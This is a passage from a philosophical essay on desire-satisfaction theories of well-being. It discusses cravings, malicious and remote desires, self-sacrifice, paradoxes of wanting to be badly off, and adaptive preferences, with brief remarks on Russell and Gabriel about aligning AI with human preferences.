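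It is also unclear what genuine attraction is. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), which is mainly about whether AI systems can have well-being, suggests that it may depend on how a desire arises. A person is then genuinely attracted to an action when reasoning towards one of their basic goals disposes them to do it. Addiction would not count, because the drug hijacks the normal process, and neither would rote habit. This gives the right result for the man with the radios. But it seems to reverse Heathwood's verdict on the smoker, because his resolve not to smoke comes from reasoning about his health, while his longing for a cigarette does not.

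### Wanting and liking in the brain

Heathwood connects his proposal with the work of the psychologist Kent Berridge, who argues that the brain can produce "wanting" without "liking". Berridge measures liking in rats by their facial expressions. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. He measures wanting by how much the rats eat or how hard they work for food.

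In 1989, Berridge, Isabel Venier and Terry Robinson reported that they had destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in parts of rats' brains involved in reward. The rats stopped feeding themselves, but they still licked their lips as much as normal rats when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. In 2000, Cindy Wyvell and Berridge instead raised dopamine in one of these areas with small injections of amphetamine. The rats then pressed a lever for sugar much more when they met a cue they had learned to associate with it, but their facial reactions showed no extra liking for the sugar.

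Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 that addictive drugs can make the wanting system lastingly oversensitive, so that addicts crave a drug more and more without enjoying it more. They still defended this theory in a 2025 review. The separation of wanting from liking is well supported in rodents, although a rat's face may not show what it consciously feels. The human evidence is less direct. Some patients with Parkinson's disease begin to gamble or shop compulsively when they take drugs that act on dopamine, which fits the theory. But researchers often have to ask people how much they want or like something, and it is hard to separate the two in their answers. Researchers also disagree about how much of human addiction the theory explains.

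These findings make it more credible that people can be strongly driven towards things that give them no pleasure, but they fit Heathwood's distinction only loosely. Liking, in Berridge's sense, is a reaction to something a person already has, whereas people can be attracted to things they have never had. Wanting, in Berridge's sense, also involves more feeling than the disposition to turn on radios. For example, the sight of a needle can hold an addict's attention and feel like a powerful pull. Heathwood suggests counting only desires that involve liking, which would exclude this pull, but an addict who feels it might well say that the drug appeals to them.

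### Relief that is not a gain

The last repair comes from Pallies (2022), *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires*, which accepts the aversion view of what is bad for a person. Pallies adds that a person gains only by getting what they are attracted to, not by escaping what they are averse to. Ordinary desires usually mix attraction and aversion. For example, someone who wants clear skies typically likes the thought of sun and dislikes the thought of cloud.

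Pallies compares three people called Anne. The first dreads having ants all over her, and an insect researcher accidentally spills a bucket of them on her. The second has the same dread, but no ants come near her. The third doesn't care about ants. The first Anne is much worse off than the third, but the second is hardly any better off than the third. If she were, people could improve their lives by developing phobias of things that never happen. Wanting to be on television is the opposite case. Someone who daydreams about it would be delighted to appear, but missing out does her little harm, as with Jason and architecture.

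Suppose Parfit's addict takes the drug only to prevent the pain that would otherwise follow, and is averse both to being an addict and to carrying supplies. The injection then scores 0 instead of +10, because preventing pain isn't a gain. His day totals −4, while the day of the person who never became addicted totals 0, because avoiding addiction isn't a gain either.

Pallies does not share Kagan's worry about things that are both good and bad in themselves. He imagines a long car ride with an old school friend he no longer has much in common with. He is both attracted and averse to the ride, and thinks it may well be both good and bad for him.

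A more serious difficulty is that relief can be wonderful. When a three-day migraine lifts, the next hour may be the best of the week. Pallies can say that the hour is good because the person is now strongly attracted to being free of pain. But then an addict who revels in his relief every morning benefits too. Heathwood also points out that Pallies's cases are compatible with a mixed view, on which escaping an aversion does a little good. If each injection were worth even a fraction of a point, and the addict barely minded being addicted, the small benefits would again add up in favour of taking the drug.

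### One more video

Cravings are usually less dramatic than this. Suppose a woman in bed picks up her phone at half past eleven and opens an app that automatically plays one short video after another. She watches sixty in an hour. Her desire for each new video has a strength of 2, and her desire to be asleep has a strength of 30 throughout the hour. Afterwards, she wishes she had gone to sleep.

If every desire counts, watching scores 60 × 2 − 30 = +90. Going straight to bed scores 30 − 2 = +28, with 30 for the sleep and −2 for the one video she would have wanted but not seen. These figures leave out the next day, when tiredness may frustrate enough of her desires to make the hour bad on balance, as the allergy did with the pie. The repairs still differ on whether the hour itself benefited her.

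That depends partly on why she kept watching. She may have found the videos delightful, found them dull but felt restless whenever she tried to stop, or kept scrolling out of habit. The table shows which option each theory ranks higher, assuming that she wishes she felt no pull towards the phone, has a settled preference for early nights, and sleep really appeals to her.

| What counts | Delighted by the videos | Restless if she stops | Watching from habit |
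|---|---|---|---|
| Every desire | Watching | Watching | Watching |
| Only desires she wants to have | Bed | Bed | Bed |
| Only global desires | Bed | Bed | Bed |
| Only genuine attraction | Watching | Watching | Bed |
| Attraction as gain, aversion as loss | Watching | Bed | Bed |

Heathwood and Pallies would disagree about the restless viewer. Heathwood thinks that if Lois really feared a dinosaur attack, being spared one would be good in itself for her. By the same reasoning, each of the viewer's sixty escapes from a restlessness she truly wants to be rid of is a small benefit to her. Pallies would say that each escape only returns her to where she would have been without the restlessness. Pallies's answer seems better, because otherwise an app could benefit its users by making them uneasy whenever they put it down and relieving the unease when they picked it up again.

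The two verdicts based on her reflective wishes are less secure than they appear in the table. Her wish that she had gone to bed is about sleep, not about her other desires. If she doesn't object to feeling drawn to the phone, the lenient filter keeps all sixty desires. A global theory applies only if she has a preference about some part of her life considered as a whole, and it is unclear whether a single hour is a large enough part. It is easier to conclude from such a theory that a year of these nights was bad for her than that this one was.

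The attraction theory's verdict also depends on how she feels about sleep. If she merely thinks going to bed is sensible, as the smoker thought not smoking was, then the lost sleep doesn't count against the hour, and the habitual viewer's two options both score zero. The app would record the same sixty views in all these cases.

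## Does satisfying a malicious, pointless or remote desire benefit the person who has it?

A person may seem to gain nothing by getting what they want, even if they find it deeply appealing and have no wish to stop wanting it. The philosopher Fred Feldman imagines a terrorist who hates children, wants above all to see them suffer, and devotes his life to a campaign of terror that succeeds. A desire theory that puts no limit on which desires count implies that the terrorist's life is going very well for him. Many philosophers think no true theory could imply this.

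### Does the sadist gain?

The case looks so damning partly because it is easy to run three claims together:

- The terrorist is better off when the children suffer.
- His gain counts morally in favour of the outcome.
- Other people have a reason to help him.

Heathwood argues that a theory of well-being implies only that the terrorist is better off. How good an outcome is depends on everyone affected, and perhaps on whether they deserve what they enjoy. Any conclusion about what someone should do requires a further moral principle. We also rank lives by virtue, dignity and achievement, and Heathwood thinks much of our revulsion comes from how low the terrorist's life ranks by those measures.

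He also uses our outrage as evidence. He argues that we are outraged partly because the terrorist is doing well despite being a terrible person, and that this injustice would not exist if the terrorist gained nothing. But someone who denies that cruelty benefits the terrorist could instead attribute the outrage to the children's suffering and the fact that the terrorist goes unpunished.

Accepting that the terrorist benefits also leads Heathwood to a conclusion that some readers will reject. He holds that whatever is good for a person gives that person a reason to bring it about, so he grants that the terrorist has a reason to do what he does, though moral reasons may heavily outweigh it. He denies only that the terrorist's gain by itself gives anyone else a reason.

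### Leaving malice out of the sum

Utilitarians judge outcomes by adding up everyone's well-being, so it matters a great deal to them whether the sadist's gain counts morally. Suppose a thousand spectators each want, with strength 2, to watch a prisoner being tortured, and the prisoner wants, with strength 1,000, not to be tortured. Torture scores 2,000 − 1,000 = +1,000 and mercy scores 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000, so a simple sum favours torture.

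Harsanyi blocked this result in the same 1977 paper that stated his principle of preference autonomy. He excluded desires that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice from social utility, the total that a utilitarian tries to increase. He argued that utilitarian concern for other people is based on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another. The sadist still belongs to the moral community, but his hostile desires do not count in its decisions.

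The political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of exclusion "laundering preferences" in a 1986 essay of that name. He distinguished it from limiting what a government may do after adding up everyone's preferences, as a bill of rights does. In the torture case, the government could leave the spectators' desires out of the total, or it could count them and still forbid torture whatever the total.

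Neither method shows that the sadist gains nothing, and Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy implies that the sadist does gain. Excluding malicious desires only means that we don't count this gain when we decide what to do. It may also leave some effects of malice in the sum. If cancelling the torture makes the spectators miserable, their desire not to be miserable isn't malicious, so it still counts, and with enough spectators such desires would outweigh the victim's. A right against torture avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the number of spectators.

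It can also be hard to tell which preferences to exclude. Two burglary victims may both want the burglar to go to prison, one out of spite and the other because she thinks it just. Harsanyi's rule excludes only the spiteful preference, so applying it requires knowing each victim's motive.

### Information and worth

An informed-desire theorist might hope that nobody who fully understood suffering would want to cause it. Heathwood sees no reason to expect this in every case. People who do expect it may be unknowingly assuming that becoming informed removes desires for things that aren't good to get, and a desire theorist can't assume this.

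*The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* considers a member of the Ku Klux Klan who wants African Americans to suffer. If his hatred rests on false factual beliefs, full information might remove the desire. But he may have been taught as a child that black people are bad or inferior. An informed-desire theory supplies only non-evaluative facts, which might not change that evaluative belief. Vividly picturing a victim's pain might even strengthen a sadist's desire.

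The paper instead defends a hybrid theory, which starts with a list of goods such as friendship, health and accomplishment. Something benefits a person only if it is an instance of one of these goods and the person desires either that thing or that kind of good. For example, someone who wants aesthetic experience can benefit from a song they had never heard of. Other people's suffering is not on the list, so the Klansman gains nothing from it.

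The hybrid theory has problems too. It implies that someone with no desire for health is no better off for being healthy, which objective-list theorists find absurd. It is also less clear than it seems that the theory denies the terrorist any benefit. Lists of objective goods usually include pleasure, and he takes pleasure in what he does. His campaign may also be a difficult and skilful accomplishment. To conclude that he gains nothing, a hybrid theorist must exclude malicious pleasures and accomplishments too, and the reasons for excluding them seem to be moral. It seems simpler to accept that he benefits and condemn what he does, since everyone has to condemn it whichever theory they hold.

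### Asking a machine to hurt someone

The computer scientist Stuart Russell discusses malice in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he proposes building machines that aim to satisfy human preferences. He represents how much Alice likes an outcome as her own well-being plus some multiple of Bob's:

U(Alice) = w(Alice) + c × w(Bob)

If Alice cares about Bob, *c* is positive, and if she is a sadist, it is negative. If *c* is −0.5, an act that takes 10 points from Bob gives Alice 5. A machine that added up these scores would not do this for one sadist like Alice, but it would for three, who would gain 15 points between them. Russell cites Harsanyi and thinks it reasonable for designers to make machines disregard sadistic preferences.

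Envy has a similar structure. If Alice gives weight *e* to how far ahead of Bob she is, her score is w(Alice) + e × (w(Alice) − w(Bob)). This equals (1 + e) × w(Alice) − e × w(Bob), so she again prefers Bob to do worse, other things being equal. Envy is harder to disregard than sadism because much ordinary ambition involves wanting to outdo other people.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel points out that people can prefer things that harm themselves or others. This makes it difficult to align AI with people's preferences, because developers need another standard for deciding which preferences an AI system should act on. Gabriel looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse.

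Suppose a man asks an AI assistant to write anonymous messages that will frighten his former partner into leaving town. The harm to her is enough to justify refusing, so the developer does not have to claim that the man would gain nothing. On an actual-desire theory, he would gain something. He might be worse off on balance if the police traced the messages, but refusing would be just as justified if he were certain to get away with it. The assistant can honestly tell him that the messages would terrify her, but perhaps not that they would fail to make him feel better.

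### Counting blades of grass

Rawls imagined a talented man whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass in park squares and lawns. The man harms nobody, so a desire theorist can't explain our doubts about his life by calling it wicked.

Heathwood asks what makes counting grass pointless. The reason can't be that it leads to nothing else, because the man wants to do it for its own sake. Nor can it be that counting is morally neutral, because so are playing the piano and collecting stamps. If those hobbies have a point because they are fun, counting grass can have the same point for him. Perhaps it is pointless because it lacks excellence, but Heathwood thinks excellence is a different measure of a life from well-being. He adds that refusing to let the man count would probably harm him.

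To test whether the worth of an activity affects well-being, Heathwood imagines the twins spending an hour in a dentist's waiting room, one hearing the background music he likes and the other hearing the Mozart he likes. They want and enjoy what they hear equally. It is hard to say why the one with worse taste would be worse off during that hour. The comparison is less persuasive about a whole lifetime. Heathwood says that tossing a ball against a wall for an afternoon is quaint, but doing it for a lifetime is pathetic. A summative theorist can say that the grass-counter, like the monk, might have found more to want in another life. If he would not have, the theorist must accept that he is doing well.

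It is easier to accept that the man benefits from counting if the counting attracts him. If he only feels driven to count, as Quinn's man is driven to turn on radios, a theory based on attraction implies that he gains nothing. We may doubt that he is doing well because we imagine him as driven in this way. Our intuitions about someone with such unusual desires may also be unreliable. *The Missing Desires Objection* uses more familiar examples, such as people who want money or fame for its own sake, which are harder to dismiss for that reason.

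### The stranger on the train

Some desires are sensible but seem to have nothing to do with the well-being of the person who has them. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe is a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit finding out. It seems implausible that the recovery makes Parfit's life go better. In Kagan's starker example, someone wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime, and it is.

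Mark Overvold proposed in 1980 that a desire matters to a person's well-being only if what they want could not be the case at a given time unless they existed at that time. On this view, Parfit does not benefit when the stranger he wants to recover does so, because the stranger could recover whether or not Parfit existed. Nor can anything that happens after a person's death benefit them. But a football team can also win without a particular fan, so the proposal implies that the win does not benefit the fan. Heathwood finds this implausible when the fan wants the win more than anything.

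Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, argues that people benefit only while they want something, it is the case, and they are aware of both. In his example, an author living under a repressive regime gives his manuscript to a friend, who smuggles it abroad and publishes it. The book succeeds, but the author never hears about it. Although his desire is about his own life's work, Forrester thinks he gains no more than Parfit does. On this theory, Parfit would benefit if he learned of the recovery while he still wanted it.

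The usual objection to requiring awareness is that many people think an affair harms the deceived spouse even if the spouse never discovers it. The objection is strongest against a view Heathwood proposed in 2006, on which it is enough to believe that one has what one wants. On that view, the deceived spouse is as well off as someone in a faithful marriage, and the experience machine can provide everything that matters. Forrester also requires the desire to be satisfied, so he can say that the affair deprives the spouse of the benefit of a faithful marriage, since nobody can be aware of faithfulness that doesn't exist. This makes the spouse worse off than they would otherwise have been, but it does not explain how the affair could be bad in itself, unless undiscovered frustrations count even though undiscovered satisfactions don't.

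Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, doubts that Parfit's lack of awareness explains why the stranger's recovery doesn't benefit him, because he does not seem to benefit even if someone tells him about it. Barrett proposes counting only what a person wants *for their own sake*, meaning for the sake of that person, not just as an end in itself. A desire then has four parts: who has it, what they want, how strongly, and for whose sake. A father may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own, and her winning benefits him only in the second case. Parfit wants the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, so the recovery does not benefit Parfit.

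This distinction also appeared in the criticism of ideal advisors, where John wanted, for his own sake, his neighbour to clean the path. The theory would be circular if wanting something for one's own sake just meant wanting it because it would be good for oneself. Barrett avoids this by treating "for whose sake" as a basic feature of desire that needs no further explanation. The restriction naturally implies that satisfying the desire about the stranger doesn't benefit the person who has it. But it also implies, more harshly, that devoted parents don't benefit when a child flourishes if they wanted this purely for the child's sake. Heathwood thinks such parents do sometimes benefit when their children do well. The restriction also fails to exclude malicious desires, since a sadist can want, for his own sake, his victim to suffer.

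### Can anyone sacrifice their own good?

Overvold developed his restriction in response to a different objection, that desire theories make self-sacrifice impossible. He describes a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. The father cannot afford it, so he arranges his own death, disguised as an accident, and his life insurance pays the fees.

The father's act looks like a sacrifice because he acts voluntarily, knows what he is doing, and ends up worse off than he could have been. According to Overvold, a desire theory cannot allow all three. If the father acts voluntarily, he does what he most wants to do. If he is also fully informed, the theory counts what he most wants as best for him, so he sacrifices nothing.

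Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, replies that the argument works only if the best life for a person is the one they prefer. A summative theory can rank a person's possible lives differently than the person does. Suppose that the father's desire to send his sons to college has a strength of 50, and that living would give him a net +600 from his other desires over the following decades. Dying gives him at most +50, while living gives him 600 − 50 = +550, after subtracting the frustrated desire about college. He can know this and still prefer to die, because he cares more about his sons' futures than about his own. As in the trolley case, the theory implies that he chose what was worse for him.

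The reply depends on the many future desires that the father gives up. Heathwood therefore considers a case in which everything happens in one evening. Alice badly wants to go dancing with her friends, but she volunteers at a soup kitchen because she thinks it is right. She could leave at any time but doesn't, which suggests that she wants to be there more than she wants to go dancing. A summative theory may therefore seem to imply that the evening went better for her than if she had gone dancing.

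That conclusion wrongly uses the desires she has at the soup kitchen to judge an evening at the disco. Once she was dancing, she would probably want to be there more, and want to be at the soup kitchen less. With invented strengths, the two evenings might score like this:

| | At the soup kitchen | At the disco |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to be at the soup kitchen | strength 8: +8 | strength 3: −3 |
| Wants to be at the disco | strength 6: −6 | strength 9: +9 |
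| Wants to keep dancing with her partner | no such desire | strength 4: +4 |
| Total | +2 | +10 |

She stays at the soup kitchen because 8 is more than 6, but she gives up 8 points of well-being by staying. A critic could stipulate that her desires would not change, so that she would spend the whole evening at the disco wishing she were at the soup kitchen. Heathwood replies that volunteering would then be much less clearly a sacrifice.

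Another explanation is that only genuine attraction counts. The +8 then remains if Alice is delighted to help, as in the pizza case, but disappears if she volunteers out of duty and finds nothing appealing about it.

### Wanting to be badly off

Richard Kraut describes a man who feels so guilty about his past crimes that he punishes himself by taking a boring, arduous job. It makes him miserable, as he intended. The case looks like a clear counterexample to desire-satisfaction theories, since he is badly off because he got what he wanted. Heathwood replies that being bored involves wanting to do something else, so the man's desires are frustrated every day at work. Satisfying his desire to be badly off is good in itself for him, but it must count for less than the frustration, or he would not be badly off.

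This works as long as there is enough frustration. Bradley (2006), in *A paradox for some theories of welfare*, describes a case where there is not. Epimenides has two desires. He wants an apple, with strength 5, and does not get it. He also wants his life to go badly, with strength 10. On a summative theory:

1. Suppose that his life is going badly. His desire for this is satisfied, so his total is −5 + 10 = +5.
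2. A life with a total of +5 is going well, so his life is not going badly after all.
3. Suppose instead that his life is not going badly. Both desires are then frustrated, so his total is −5 − 10 = −15.
4. A life with a total of −15 is going badly, which contradicts the supposition in line 3.

Epimenides' life therefore goes badly if and only if it does not. Since his desires seem possible, the theory seems to be at fault.

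Bradley rejects several ways to avoid the contradiction. Excluding unworthy desires does not help, because a criminal with a sense of justice might admirably want his own life to go badly. Ignoring all desires about one's own desires would imply that a smoker who wants to lose the craving does not benefit from the loss itself. Ignoring desires about one's whole life does not help either. Suppose that on Tuesday a person wants only that Wednesday go badly, and on Wednesday wants only that Tuesday have gone well. If Tuesday went well, the desire held that day was satisfied, so Wednesday went badly. But then Wednesday's desire was frustrated, which means that Tuesday did not go well. Supposing that Tuesday went badly leads to a similar contradiction.

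Heathwood responds that paradoxes like this arise whatever theory of well-being one holds. If someone's only desire is that none of their desires be satisfied, that desire is satisfied if and only if it is not. Whatever solves that paradox should also solve the one about well-being. Bradley is not convinced that any defence fully succeeds. The thought that one's life is going badly is ordinary, and it causes trouble only in combination with certain theories. Simple hedonism avoids the problem because it does not make the value of a pleasure depend on whether what pleases the person is true.

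Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, considers denying that anyone can have Epimenides' desires. This would also mean denying that A could want only that B be well off while B wants only that A be badly off. Those desires also lead to a contradiction, but it seems perfectly possible for two people to have them.

Skow's own solution is to let desires be satisfied to different degrees. Suppose that a person's well-being, W, can range from −40 to +40 at any moment. A desire to be badly off is fully satisfied at −40, fully frustrated at +40, and neither at 0. In between, its degree of satisfaction is −W/40. Epimenides' well-being must then fit this equation:

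W = −5 + 10 × (−W/40)

The solution is W = −4. His desire to be badly off is satisfied to a degree of one tenth, which adds 1 point to the −5 from the missing apple, so he is slightly badly off without contradiction. The example uses this range and a straight-line relationship only for simplicity. Skow shows that a consistent answer always exists as long as the desire's satisfaction falls continuously as well-being rises.

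The solution requires a theory of partial satisfaction, which Skow does not fully provide. If someone wants to run a marathon in three hours and finishes in 3:01, it is unclear whether this adds to their well-being or subtracts from it. Skow must also deny that anyone can have an all-or-nothing desire to be badly off, which any negative level of well-being would satisfy completely and any other level would not satisfy at all. Someone full of self-loathing might insist that they have this desire. Skow replies that people may not be able to tell by reflection how far different outcomes would satisfy their desires.

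## What if people have learned to want only what they can get?

Some people have everything they want because they no longer want the things they couldn't get. Many philosophers think such people may be doing badly, even when their desires aren't compulsive, malicious or pointless. Heathwood lists this case among those a desire theory may be unable to handle.

### The fox and the grapes

The political theorist Jon Elster named the problem in *Sour grapes* (1982), titled after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. An *adaptive preference* is one that has weakened or changed to fit what the person can get. Elster was criticizing utilitarianism. If society should give people what they want, then keeping the fox away from the grapes does him no harm, since he doesn't want them. But he lost interest only because he couldn't have them, so his lack of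 interest is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

The fox in the fable may still like sweet grapes but have persuaded himself that these are sour, in which case tasting one would correct him. Or his taste may have changed, so that he wouldn't enjoy the grapes even if he reached them. The changed taste is harder for a desire theorist to handle because it involves no false belief.

Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from those produced by character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to want less, as Stoics try to do. The fox's desires change through a process that he neither chooses nor notices. So for Elster, whether a preference is adaptive depends on how it arose. Suppose that two people can no longer afford to travel. One sees no point in longing for Rome and spends a year learning to enjoy her own town. The other finds that foreign places have begun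 to bore him. They now want the same things, but only the second person's preference is adaptive in Elster's sense.

### Contentment in bad circumstances

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to very poor women. Sen cited a 1944 health survey of an area near Calcutta, done just after the great Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, although widows tended to have less food and medical care. The survey is good evidence that people's reports can be a poor guide to their circumstances, but weaker evidence about their desires, since a widow who does not call herself ill may still want to be healthier.

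Nussbaum's examples come from her visits to India. In Andhra Pradesh, she talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to question their situation. They then demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Another woman, Jayamma, carried bricks at a kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay and were never promoted. She did not protest, and Nussbaum writes that she wasted no time yearning for another way.

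Nussbaum's conclusions are mainly political. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), she argues that any defence of universal norms must treat some things people want as more central than others for political purposes. Terlazzo complains in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (2014) that Nussbaum never clearly defines an adaptive preference.

A preference can be a bad guide to policy without being a bad guide to someone's well-being. Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, argues that discussions of adaptive preferences often confuse these two faults. The kiln should pay Jayamma fairly even if she doesn't want more money, just as the state should protect a victim however much a sadist would gain from hurting them. A desire theorist can agree with all of this. The difficulty is what the theory implies about how well Jayamma is doing.

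### A career that nobody offered

Suppose that a woman of twenty wants to be a surveyor, but no firm in her region hires women. She runs a home instead, which at first she hardly cares about. Over twenty years her ambition fades without her noticing, and she comes to love domestic life. With invented strengths, her score at each age might be:

| | At 20 | At 30 | At 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to work as a surveyor | strength 10: −10 | strength 4: −4 | no such desire |
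| Wants to run a home | strength 2: +2 | strength 6: +6 | strength 9: +9 |
| Total | −8 | +2 | +9 |

Her score rises by 17 points, although her life is the same and the firms still won't hire her. Part of this rise is easy to accept, since it is surely better not to spend every day longing for a job one can't have. It is harder to accept that losing her ambition raised her score slightly more than fulfilling it at twenty would have. If a firm had hired her then and she had given up running a home, she would have scored 10 − 2 = +8. A government could therefore raise the scores of women like her either by opening the profession to them or by waiting for them to lose interest.

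Now suppose the firms start hiring women when she is forty. This satisfies none of her desires, so the change seems to be worth nothing to her. If she took a job and gave up running her home, she would score −9, 18 points less than if she stayed. The same change twenty years earlier would have been worth 16 points to her.

The restrictions that theorists use to deal with cravings and malice don't exclude her desire. She finds domestic life appealing, has no wish to stop wanting it, and wants it for her own sake. A global theory doesn't solve the problem either if, at forty, she prefers her life as a whole to the surveyor's.

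A summative theorist can reasonably reply that we should judge the reform by the desires she would have if she took the job, as with the monk who might have grown to love the garden. Suppose working outdoors with maps revived her ambition at a strength of 14, and her desire to run a home fell to 3. She would then score 14 − 3 = +11, which is 2 points more than at home. But this reply works only if her ambition would revive, and it does not change the rise in her score between the ages of twenty and forty.

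### Making the best of a bad choice

The philosopher H. E. Baber (2017) argues in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* that most of the women in these stories never stopped preferring something better. In Baber's sense, a person prefers one thing to another if she is disposed to choose it over the other when she has the relevant information. She doesn't have to long for it, so she can prefer something she never thinks about or has never heard of.

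Elster's fox jumps for the grapes as soon as they come within reach. Baber takes this to show that his preferences didn't change, and ranks his options like this:

1. He has the grapes and feels no frustration.
2. He has no grapes and feels no frustration.
3. He has no grapes and feels frustrated.

When the fox stops longing for the grapes, he moves from third place to second. He is better off than before, but he would be better off still if he had the grapes. Baber gives an example from her own dieting. She has trained herself to walk past the bread and cheese in the supermarket without craving them, but she would still be better off if somebody invented a convincing low-calorie Stilton.

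If the surveyor is like the fox, Baber's account removes most of the difficulty. The surveyor is better off content at forty than she was frustrated at twenty, and she would be better off still with a career. Baber thinks Jayamma is like the fox too. She would gladly take a better job, but she can see from the lives of other women at the kiln that she has almost no chance of getting one, so she avoids useless resentment.

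Baber is equally doubtful that Vasanti, another of the women Nussbaum describes, had adapted to abuse. Vasanti's husband beat her, but she stayed with him for years because she thought leaving would mean begging and sleeping rough. She would have preferred a home without beatings, but she preferred even a violent home to the street. She left him when her own family unexpectedly took her back.

Baber concedes to the critics that if a desire is a feeling, like a yearning or a craving, then extinguishing it is as good as satisfying it, and clean water would not benefit women who don't yearn for it. Baber therefore replaces that version of the desire theory with one that ranks outcomes as better or worse for a person but doesn't measure how well her life is going. The new version also defines preference by what people would choose, so it has to account for Heathwood's cases of people who choose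 things that don't appeal to them.

The evidence for Baber's reading is suggestive but indirect. Baber relies on Nussbaum's accounts of the women and did not interview them. If the women in Andhra Pradesh had preferred clean water all along, we would expect them to demand it once they thought they could get it. But we would also expect this if the programme had changed what they wanted. Baber finds it hard to imagine them saying beforehand that they liked dirty water and enjoyed being malnourished. This seems right about water and food, which almost everyone wants, but it is less convincing about surveying, since plenty of people who could become surveyors have no interest in it.

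Baber accepts that preferences sometimes change to suit a person's situation. During a 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm, several hostages grew attached to the robbers. One of them, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the prime minister by telephone to let her leave with the robbers, and later said her values had changed. Unlike the fox, these hostages didn't take the chance to escape. Baber thinks such changes are rare. Their rarity matters a lot for development policy, but less for the theory, because a single possible case is enough to raise the objection. Baber's account also implies that if the surveyor would now choose the home over the career with both open to her, the career would not be better for her.

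### Would information undo the adaptation?

Information would help some of these women. Vasanti needed to know only that her family would take her in, and the women in Andhra Pradesh needed to know that the local government might respond if they protested.

Baber argues that ignorance of other ways of life can have a similar effect. When pollsters asked women in Nigeria whether a husband may beat his wife, 44 per cent said yes in 2003 and 21 per cent in 2013. In Benin the figure fell from 39 to 10 per cent over a similar period. Baber suggests that many who said yes were describing the local rules, which they did not distinguish from what was right because they knew of no others. In one study of several African countries, household wealth and secondary or higher education were the most consistent predictors of rejecting wife-beating. This fits Baber's explanation, though schooling and money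 change more about a woman's life than what she knows. An informed-desire theorist can use the explanation without breaking the rule against evaluative information, since it is a non-evaluative fact that women elsewhere live under different rules.

The surveyor does not seem to be missing any facts. She knows what the work is like and why she never got it, so the outcome depends on how the theorist defines an informed desire.

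Sidgwick's version is the most promising because he supposes that the person believes she could get the thing by trying. If hopelessness alone has dulled the surveyor's ambition, imagining her without it should bring the ambition back. But this supposition is false of her situation, so it does more than supply information. It also won't bring the ambition back if twenty years at home have really changed her tastes.

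Rawls asks which plan of life would best realise her more fundamental desires, but these may be the desires that have adapted. On Brandt's version, she would call the facts to mind vividly and repeatedly. She might remember how much she loved maps, or think of the home and children she would have had less time for. It is hard to predict which thought would change her desires more, and either result would be as open to doubt as the nervous traveller's new dislike of flying.

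Railton's ideal advisor may have the same problem. If the woman's fully informed self still has her present tastes, it may want her to stay at home. An advisor who had fully experienced a surveyor's life might recommend that life instead, but this would be good advice only if the woman herself could still come to enjoy it.

Good information can even cause adaptation. Jayamma became resigned because she judged her chances correctly, and a more accurate forecast might only have made her more resigned. This weakens a common argument for informed-desire theories, that we need them to explain what is wrong with preferences formed under oppression. They can explain cases like Vasanti's, where the person has made a mistake, but they can't be relied on to explain what is wrong when someone has understood her situation and come to want what it allows.

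### When adapting is reasonable

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. Suppose a teenager dreams of playing professional basketball but stops growing too soon. He gradually loses interest in playing and comes to love coaching. Most people would think that satisfying his new desire is good for him, even if it developed without his noticing.

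Bruckner distinguishes good adaptations from bad ones by the person's own appraisal. The coach can look back, see how his preference arose, and be glad to have it. This seems a better test of well-being than Elster's, because a person can be right to keep a desire with an unflattering history. The surveyor also passes Bruckner's test if she understands why her ambition faded and still endorses the life she came to love.

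This test is weak because her appraisal may have adapted along with her desires. If she has come to believe that surveying is unsuitable for women, she will approve of having lost interest in it. Requiring her to reflect with full information would bring back all the problems of that requirement, and Bruckner thinks it would be too much to ask. He acknowledges that he has not fully worked out what kind of reflection should count.

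Serene Khader's book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* uses a different standard. Khader defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with basic flourishing, that a person forms in conditions that don't support flourishing, and that we believe the person might change if they examined it and lived in better conditions. Khader keeps the idea of flourishing vague on purpose, so that aid workers have to fill it in by talking with the people they want to help. On this definition, a settled preference for eating too little would be adaptive, but the coach's preference is not, because a coach can flourish. The surveyor's case is harder to judge, because a minimal idea of flourishing may not require everyone to have a career outside the home.

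Khader also describes how outsiders misjudge people. They may mistake a choice among bad options for what a person wants most, as Baber thinks Nussbaum did with Jayamma. They may overlook trade-offs that circumstances force on people. For example, a woman may risk HIV infection because refusing her husband would mean losing his income and her physical safety, not because she thinks little of her health. Outsiders may also see deprivation in a way of life that is merely unfamiliar.

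Khader accepts that people can act rationally on an adaptive preference, and thinks that in such cases we should change only the conditions they live in. Ann Cudd, who reviewed the book, asks why we should call these preferences adaptive when there is nothing wrong with them and the problem is the options people have.

Khader's approach doesn't repair the desire theory. If a preference is bad because it keeps someone from flourishing, then flourishing matters whether or not she wants it, and a desire theorist can't accept this as an account of well-being. The last part of the definition does bring in something like informed desire, but it also means that if nothing would ever change the surveyor's mind, her preference doesn't count as adaptive, however it arose. Khader admits that people who really don't prefer to flourish are difficult cases for the approach.

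### Is adaptation the real problem?

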